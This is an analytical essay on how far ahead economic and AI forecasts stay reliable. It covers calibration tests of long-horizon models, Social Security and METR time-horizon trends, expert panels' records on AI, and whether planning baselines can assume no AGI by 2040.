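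Each model received the first 48 years of a series and forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The test then moved forward a year and repeated until the data ran out. Each forecast included a range that should contain the true average 68 percent of the time. Ranges that contained it far less often were too narrow, and ranges that contained it far more often were too wide.

In the simplest model, each year varies independently around the past average. In the second, a high or low value drifts back to the average over several years. In the third, the random walk, the forecast starts from the latest value, and changes are unpredictable and permanent. The economists Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson built the other three from slow cycles in the data. The most flexible of these does not require the user to decide how long changes last.

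The table shows how often the true average fell inside the range for the typical series, with the middle half of results in brackets. The "steady" group contains growth of GDP per person, productivity, inflation, money supply, population and share returns. The "wandering" group contains interest rates, exchange rates and investment as a share of GDP, which can stay high or low for decades.

| Variables and model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
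|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, drift back to average | 70% (61–80) | 66% (53–78) | 54% (28–80) |
| Steady, flexible slow cycles | 73% (66–80) | 67% (55–77) | 58% (32–81) |
| Steady, past average | 50% (39–66) | 42% (27–63) | 27% (13–59) |
| Wandering, random walk | 70% (58–77) | 72% (39–84) | 78% (44–89) |
| Wandering, past average | 13% (10–20) | 9% (6–12) | 4% (0–12) |

For the steady variables, the best models' coverage is close to 68 percent at 10 and 25 years, even though the test period includes the Depression and the Second World War. For the wandering variables, the random walk does well at 10 years. Its typical result at 25 years is also good, but individual results vary widely. Lunsford and West call the 25-year performance tolerable because a check on the full set of probabilities came out reasonably well. At 50 years, they found no model well calibrated for either group.

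The failure at 50 years may partly reflect a lack of data. After its first 48 years, a 150-year series contains at most two separate 50-year periods. Even a perfect model would produce scattered results with so few periods. If the two were independent, its 68 percent ranges would contain the outcome both times with probability 46 percent, once with probability 44 percent, and neither time with probability 10 percent. Data from many countries help less than they seem to, because the same wars and inflations hit most of them. Lunsford and West have good evidence that simple ranges work at 25 years, and weaker evidence about how badly they fail at 50.

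Choosing the wrong model reduced accuracy more than distance did. For interest rates and similar variables, the past-average model's ranges held the true value only 13 percent of the time at ten years, much worse than the random walk's ranges did at 50 years. An official who assumes that interest rates will return to their historical average, and puts a narrow range around it, will probably be wrong well before the length of her forecast becomes a problem. The random walk does better by using much wider ranges, typically about 6.5 times as wide as the past-average model's at 25 years.

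### Social Security's projections and the models' ranges

An earlier version of the study compared such ranges with projections from the US Social Security Administration, which runs the federal pension system and projects up to 75 years ahead. The agency publishes a central projection with a low-cost and a high-cost alternative, mostly without saying how likely the outcome is to fall between the two alternatives. The figures below, from NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022), are yearly averages for 2021 to 2045.

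| Variable | Social Security projection | Models' forecast, with 68% range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of GDP per person | 1.6% (1.2 to 2.1) | 1.5% (0.7 to 2.3) |
| Productivity growth | 1.6% (1.2 to 1.9) | 1.5% (1.0 to 2.0) |
| Inflation | 2.4% (1.8 to 3.0) | 2.4% (−0.4 to 5.1) |
| Long-term interest rate | 4.1% (3.3 to 5.1) | 1.0% (−1.7 to 3.7) |

The two sources give nearly the same forecasts for growth and productivity. The models' range for inflation is more than four times as wide as the agency's. For interest rates, the central figures differ too, with the agency's above the top of the models' range. The models may have been less accurate for interest rates, since they started from the exceptionally low rates of 2020, and American long-term rates passed 4 percent within three years. Lunsford and West found that their models worked less well for interest rates than for the other variables.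 But the agency's range of less than two percentage points still looks too narrow, given that rates moved by more than three points within those three years.

The sources agree best on growth, but even that range is wide after 25 years. GDP per person would be 19 percent higher in 2045 than in 2020 if it grew 0.7 percent a year, and 77 percent higher if it grew 2.3 percent. The true figure has about one chance in three of falling outside that range. Half the width of the range is 0.8 points a year, compared with 0.64 in the illustrative arithmetic for 25 years, so the inputs to that arithmetic slightly understated the uncertainty.

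Interest rates matter at least as much as growth for the federal budget. In the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, the government owes 120 percent of GDP in 2036. If the interest rate were 2.7 points above the forecast, which is half the width of the models' range, a debt of that size would eventually cost another 3.2 percent of GDP every year. The office expects net interest to be 4.6 percent of GDP in 2036, so a fairly ordinary error in the interest rate could raise interest costs by more than two-thirds.

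### Whether "a decade or two" is the right limit

How far ahead a baseline is useful depends on how large an error the planner can accept. With the illustrative inputs, an official who can accept a 10 percent error in the size of the economy can use the baseline for about 13 years. If she can accept 15 percent, she can use it for 23 years, and with 20 percent, 33 years. Using it for "a decade or two" therefore means accepting an error of 8 to 13 percent. That is reasonable for estimating the cost of a fund that takes a fixed share of GDP, but too large for deciding whether the government can pay its debts.

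How far ahead a baseline can usefully extend also depends on the variable. For the number of adults, two decades is a cautious limit, because nearly everyone who will be an adult by then has already been born. For growth and productivity, 25 years is defensible if the baseline includes a range about as wide as the models' and not just a central figure. Interest rates are worth fixing in a baseline for about ten years, after which the planner would do better to vary them along with the other uncertainties.

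For disputed borders, ten years is also about the limit for relying on case-by-case forecasts. At 25 years, a planner who gave each of the 40 borders the same 23 percent chance of changing would have done almost as well as the forecasters. She could not have known that figure in 1997, but a reference class of older disputes might have given her a similar one. One small study suggests that nuclear proliferation is predictable for longer. For new technologies, nobody has measured the decline in accuracy well enough to justify any particular limit. Official projections of energy and budgets have sometimes been badly wrong in much less than a decade.

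Averaging several people's forecasts can extend the useful horizon a little. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging helped most at 25 years, where a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate way of combining them. They think people disagree about the next five or ten years because they know different things, but disagree about the next 25 mostly because of random error, which averaging reduces.

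In these measurements, accuracy declines gradually, faster for some variables than for others, with no sudden drop at 10, 20 or 25 years. But the measurements are averages over many forecasts, and a single trend can go from useful to misleading in a year or two. Suppose each trend in a baseline is a good guide until it breaks, and has a 2 percent chance of breaking in any year. The baseline's average accuracy will then fall gradually as trends break, with 18 percent broken after 10 years, 33 percent after 20 and 64 percent after 50.

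Ten years of a trend holding is therefore weaker evidence about the next ten than it seems. If the yearly risk of a break is 2 percent, a trend that has held for a decade still has an 18 percent chance of breaking in the next one. Its survival is reassuring only if the planner was unsure of the risk beforehand and can now lower her estimate of it.

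## Whether a baseline can leave out transformative AI

A planner can unintentionally depart from a trend by assuming something that would be unlikely if the trend continued. For his 2040 list, Kokotajlo assumed that nobody would have built AGI, but that computing would keep getting cheaper, models would keep getting bigger and chatbots would keep gaining users. One respondent objected that these assumptions were unlikely to hold together. If developers spend nineteen years building ever larger models and still have no AGI, the models have probably disappointed them along the way.

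The respondent pictured something like the end of earlier AI booms. Engineers would solve the problems that suited their methods, such as those with huge ready-made data sets, and find that those methods worked badly on most real tasks. Companies would use AI for game graphics and for text that nobody reads closely. Self-driving cars would continue to seem imminent. Investors would stop paying for very large models, which would then grow only as computing and data became cheaper.

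Kokotajlo replied that he had tried to include only AI developments that already seemed settled and would arrive even without AGI. He asked whether self-driving cars or a billion-dollar model in 2025 would convince the respondent that AGI was near. The respondent said self-driving cars would shift his view significantly, but a billion-dollar model would mostly show how close investors thought AGI was. Kokotajlo found the stalled world plausible and admitted he had trouble reasoning from an assumption he did not expect to come true.

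### What the assumption does to the trends

Suppose the AI trends continue to 2040 with probability 0.6. If they continue, AGI arrives by then with probability 0.8, and if they stall, with probability 0.2. The world can then reach 2040 without AGI in two ways:

trends continue, no AGI: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

trends stall, no AGI: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The total probability of no AGI is 0.44, and the probability that the trends continue and there is no AGI is 0.12. If a planner assumes no AGI, her estimate that the trends will continue should therefore fall from 60 percent to 27 percent (0.12/0.44).

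This damages some entries on the list more than others. Suppose models of GPT-3's size are certain to become free to run if the trends continue, and 95 percent likely to if they stall. Assuming no AGI then lowers that entry's probability only from 98 to 96 percent, so Kokotajlo's reply works for it. But if training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-3's are 90 percent likely when the trends continue and 10 percent likely when they stall, the same assumption lowers their probability from 58 to 32 percent. It hardly changes the probabilities of entries on population, because birth rates up to 2040 are weak evidence about whether anyone will build AGI.

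The calculation treats the absence of AGI as evidence about the world, but planners sometimes mean something else by "if there is no AGI". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a conditional question about how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A crash might be more likely after a Democratic win only because a weakening economy had already turned voters against the party in power. The win would then be a sign of the crash without causing it. Similarly, the absence of AGI in 2040 would be a sign that the AI trends had stalled, but not the cause.

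An official who only wants to measure what AGI would add can ignore this problem, since a baseline need not be likely for that purpose. The problem matters only if she then treats the world without AGI as a likely future.

The reason transformative AI is absent also matters. Mowshowitz thinks companies or governments might agree to slow or pause AI development. Computing could then keep getting cheaper while developers held back from building AGI. If this possibility raised the chance of no AGI from 0.2 to 0.4 when the trends continue, the share of no-AGI worlds in which they continued would rise from 27 to 43 percent. A planner who has such an agreement in mind should say so, because the largest training runs would then be the first entry to drop from her baseline.

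### The AI entries after five years

Developers are already ahead of schedule on some of the list. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train GPT-3. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) counts among Kokotajlo's correct predictions that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25, or 160 times as many. The largest run therefore grew about 3.6 times a year after GPT-3, compared with the 1.8 times a year that the list implied. Leading developers rarely publish these figures now, but at the same pace the largest run of 2026 would be about 2,000 times GPT-3's, still only 2 percent of the list's 100,000 times. Someone would reach 100,000 times around 2030, about ten years ahead of schedule.

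The price of GPT-3's abilities fell even faster. In 2021 OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (word fragments) from its largest GPT-3 model. By late 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had found a small model that matched that model's score on a general-knowledge test and cost 6 cents per million tokens. Kokotajlo expected models of GPT-3's size to be cheap enough to run for free by 2040, and this came true for most purposes about fifteen years early. Engineers achieved it mainly by fitting the same ability into much smaller models. The hundredfold fall in the price of computing, which Kokotajlo listed separately, is still far off.

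His prediction of a billion daily chatbot users is harder to check, because companies usually report weekly users. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. If a typical weekly user opens a chatbot on three days out of seven, that is about 340 million users on an average day, and a billion daily users would require 2.3 billion weekly ones. Kokotajlo's remark in 2026 that billions of people regularly talk to chatbots therefore suggests that the prediction is close to coming true or already has, but doesn't settle it.

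Other entries have not come true. Nobody has published a model with close to 1,000 times GPT-3's parameters, because developers found better uses for the extra computing, such as training on more data. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but nearly all cars still need a driver. Household robots that can load the dishwasher and climb the stairs are not yet a common purchase.

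The list left out the most important development, AI systems doing research on AI, which happened within five years and without AGI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Kokotajlo and his critic had both described a 2040 in which AI was a product that people used, but neither had described AI systems doing this research.

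Five years of steady progress also change the worked example. Suppose such progress was certain if the trends continue to 2040 and had a 50 percent chance if they stall later. The probability that the trends continue then rises from 60 to 75 percent. The probability of no AGI falls from 44 to 35 percent, but the share of no-AGI worlds in which the trends continue rises from 27 to 43 percent. So the list's AI entries fit its central assumption of no AGI better than in 2021, but that assumption has become less likely.

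### Two doubling times

Even a planner who decides to extend the AI trends has to choose which version to extend. METR tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026) fitted a trend in January to data going back to 2019 and found that this length doubled every 196.5 days. For models released since 2024, it doubled every 88.6 days. After *t* days, the two trends differ by a factor of

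2^(*t*/88.6 − *t*/196.5).

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a task length of 320 minutes. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Time ahead | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 88.6 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 70 hours | 1,610 hours | 23 |
| 5 years | 1.7 working years | 4,200 working years | 2,500 |
| 10 years | 1,000 working years | 6.7 billion working years | 6.5 million |

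After two years, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person nearly two weeks on one trend and about ten months on the other. These would have very different effects on office jobs. After ten years, neither figure is meaningful, because no employer has a task that would take one person a thousand years. By comparison, forecasts of 2 and 3.4 percent annual economic growth give economies that differ in size by only 15 percent after a decade.

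The two trends differ by a factor of two after about five months and by a factor of ten after about eighteen months. A planner who can tolerate a tenfold error in task length can therefore extend the METR trend only that far. By contrast, the two growth forecasts take about seven years to differ by 10 percent.

Some of the gap between the trends comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, although the models had not changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a slight improvement can take a model from one to the other. GPT-4o managed tasks of about six minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed an hour in early 2025. Models crossed most of this range during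 the period with the faster trend, so the growth since 2024 may overstate how much they improved.

However, the trend itself has held up well when rechecked. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, although some people failed the tasks and METR had to estimate many of the times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for these problems and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while a consistent error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. For a planner, an error in task length is less harmful than an error in doubling time. If today's task length is off by a factor of 2.3, a predicted date shifts by three and a half months on the fast trend and eight months on the slow one, but a 10 percent error in the fast doubling time puts the predicted task length off by a factor of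 13 after ten years.

The data also can't show where the growth will end. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a steady exponential fits the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve, which levels off, looks just like an exponential early on. If it is fitted before growth has slowed, tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had by mid-2026.

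Critics dispute the level of the trend as well as its slope. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used records of how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. He found that the task length at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time was about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations had predicted.

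Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust predictions about jobs based on test results. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, as METR points out. But Naam's evidence doesn't show that progress has stopped, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours over roughly the same months. Both findings can be true if agents complete many more long tasks while still failing one short task in five. If task length on real work grew as fast as it does on METR's tests, a 33-fold gap would delay the effects by 15 months to about three years. If it grows more slowly, as Naam thinks, the delay could be much longer.

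*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed new tests for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful. Developers can train a model to code by automatically checking whether its programs run, but they have no such check for its choice of research question. If AI stays weak at tasks that can't be checked automatically, it could complete longer and longer coding tasks for years without becoming AGI. Kokotajlo's list describes such a world, where trends continue without AGI, and it is less far-fetched than his critic supposed.

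### How expert panels have done on AI

The official could ask experts instead of extending a trend. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 specialists and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of its 172 questions that came due first, including four on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

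| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models produced all four results, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Their probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the chance of all four results only if they were independent. The mistake still concerned the variable that matters most here, and the superforecasters erred the most despite having the best general forecasting records.

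The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies. For 2024, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed. A planner who reacted to the AI results by speeding up every technology in her baseline would have made these forecasts worse.

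Over all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat either "no change" or a straight continuation of the trend. The median of their forecasts did much better, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. This result supports using a baseline for slow quantities, but it gives little evidence of how well a simple trend would have predicted AI.

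Later panels have repeated the error. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14 percent of them in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent within a few weeks of the survey closing. The institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. This evidence is limited, because the set has only fifteen problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader also pointed out that earlier models had between them already solved three.

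In spring 2026 the same panel predicted the length of task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

These misses justify moving the panel's AI dates earlier, but they don't show by how much, because a test score can rise quickly while the abilities that AGI would need lag behind. The tournament results also don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because participants who did well on short-range questions didn't lean toward any particular view of long-range risks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters argued about those risks for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and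 that neither side changed the other's views much.

### How likely a 2040 without AGI is

The most direct estimate of how much weight to put on a world without AGI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If so, the median expert expected this in 2050 and gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2039, which leaves about 80 percent for a world without it by then.

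That definition is demanding. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. An AI that replaced most accountants and programmers but was a poor judge or therapist would not count, although it would lead many people to claim from a fund for displaced workers.

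Other forecasters ask about different milestones. AI Impacts, the research group where Kokotajlo once worked, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When AI Impacts asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, although the two questions sound almost alike. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when a single system will pass a list of tests, including assembling a complicated model car from instructions. Its forecasters' median date is before 2035, which implies a less than 50 percent chance that no such system will exist by 2040. The tests include physical skills that the institute leaves out, but they do not require the system to match top professionals in every office job.

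Forecasters also change their dates quickly, in both directions. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, compared when several well-known forecasters expect AI to be able to do, roughly, most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The company says it had to stretch some of their definitions to compare them. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier in the first months of 2026.

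In November METR's study of Anthropic moved many of them again. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. His 2021 model gave AGI only an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2036, but it deliberately ignored evidence of this kind. His view of what happens after AI research is fully automated changed less, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Other readers can't fully check the basis for such revisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

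The more likely a planner thinks AGI is, the stronger the critic's objection to her baseline. The table repeats the worked example for three views, using a 60 percent chance that the AI trends continue in each case.

| Chance of AGI by 2040 if trends continue | If they stall | Chance of no AGI | Chance that trends continued, given no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 80% | 53% |
| 80% | 20% | 44% | 27% |
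| 95% | 30% | 31% | 10% |

Someone who agrees with the institute's panel could hold the view in the top row. She loses little by extending the AI trends in a baseline without AGI, because she thinks AGI would probably not arrive by 2040 even if those trends continued. Someone like Kokotajlo is nearer the bottom row. He thinks a 2040 without AGI is unlikely, and that even without AGI, his AI entries would probably not all come true. His list therefore suited him poorly as a single picture of the future, though he could still use it as a set of separate predictions.

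A world without AGI may also contain transformative AI. The institute asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is the highest. On average, the experts gave a 24 percent chance to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. The combined 35 percent chance of an impact at least comparable to agriculture's is well above the roughly 20 percent they gave AGI. The panel apparently thinks AI could transform society without meeting the strict definition of AGI.

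This difference could change the official's decision. In the earlier comparison of plans for displaced workers, going without a fund had the higher expected payoff only if the baseline world was more than 75 percent likely. The panel gives a world without AGI an 80 percent chance, so she should not build the fund if she defines the baseline that way. But she should build it if she defines the baseline as a world without a technology of the millennium, which the panel gives a 65 percent chance. Neither definition measures job losses directly, so she would do better to ask forecasters about those.

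Forecasters who expect AGI soon can make the opposite mistake. Mowshowitz worries that some of them now treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and thinks a plan that fails if events take longer is as bad as one that assumes there is plenty of time. His warning applies to any baseline, because a planner who fixes AGI's arrival date in advance hides the largest uncertainty as much as one who leaves AGI out.

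### Population, buildings and institutions

A planner could respond by leaving AI out of the baseline and fixing only what changes slowly. Nearly everyone who will be an adult in 2040 is already alive. If rebuilding a city takes about 35 years, as Daniel Bell thought, 60 percent of the buildings it had in 2026 will still be standing in 2040. Pension rules and tax codes outlast most governments. These facts constrain a scenario with powerful AI as much as one without it. A company may have software in 2032 that could replace all its clerks, but it will still have a lease on their offices and contracts with their union.

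Arithmetic gives the strongest reason to think these figures would remain useful even if AI advances quickly. Suppose AI leads to a treatment in 2035 that halves the death rate of pensioners from 4 to 2 percent a year, which would be an astonishing success. By 2046, 80 percent of the 2035 group would still be alive (0.98^11), instead of 64 percent (0.96^11). The baseline would have underestimated the number of survivors by a fifth. That would be a serious problem for a pension fund, but the baseline would still be far more reliable than any forecast of what AI can do in 2046.

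Buildings are a less secure part of the baseline. If robots doubled the pace of construction from 2033, only 40 percent of the buildings of 2026, instead of 60 percent, would remain in 2040. The use of a building can also change completely while it stands. Fast AI progress could empty an office district in a few years, and the city would lose the taxes it had counted on.

The same is true of people. The official can know almost exactly how many Americans will be aged 40 to 60 in 2040, but her fund depends on how many of them have jobs. Employers can change the employment rate within a year, and it is one of the first things AI would affect. A planner could easily carry today's rate into the baseline anyway, because it looks as steady as a population figure in CBO's tables. The official should fix the number of people and vary the share who work.

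Institutions are the hardest case. They change slowly in ordinary years, which makes them look predictable, but Congress passed about $2 trillion of emergency spending in March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic's arrival. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that AI forecasters have a much worse record on these than on capabilities. They did well on computing power by extending a straight line on a graph, but that method can't predict what a legislature will do if a tenth of its voters lose their jobs. A baseline that keeps today's laws is still useful for measuring the effect of a new law, but a planner has little reason to expect today's laws to survive if AI advances quickly.

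In the most extreme scenarios, even the number of adults is uncertain. Mowshowitz calls it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027. The official can ignore this possibility when she sets contributions to her fund, because no contribution rate would matter if it happened. But a colleague deciding whether the government should slow AI development has to consider it, because that decision could change how likely it is.
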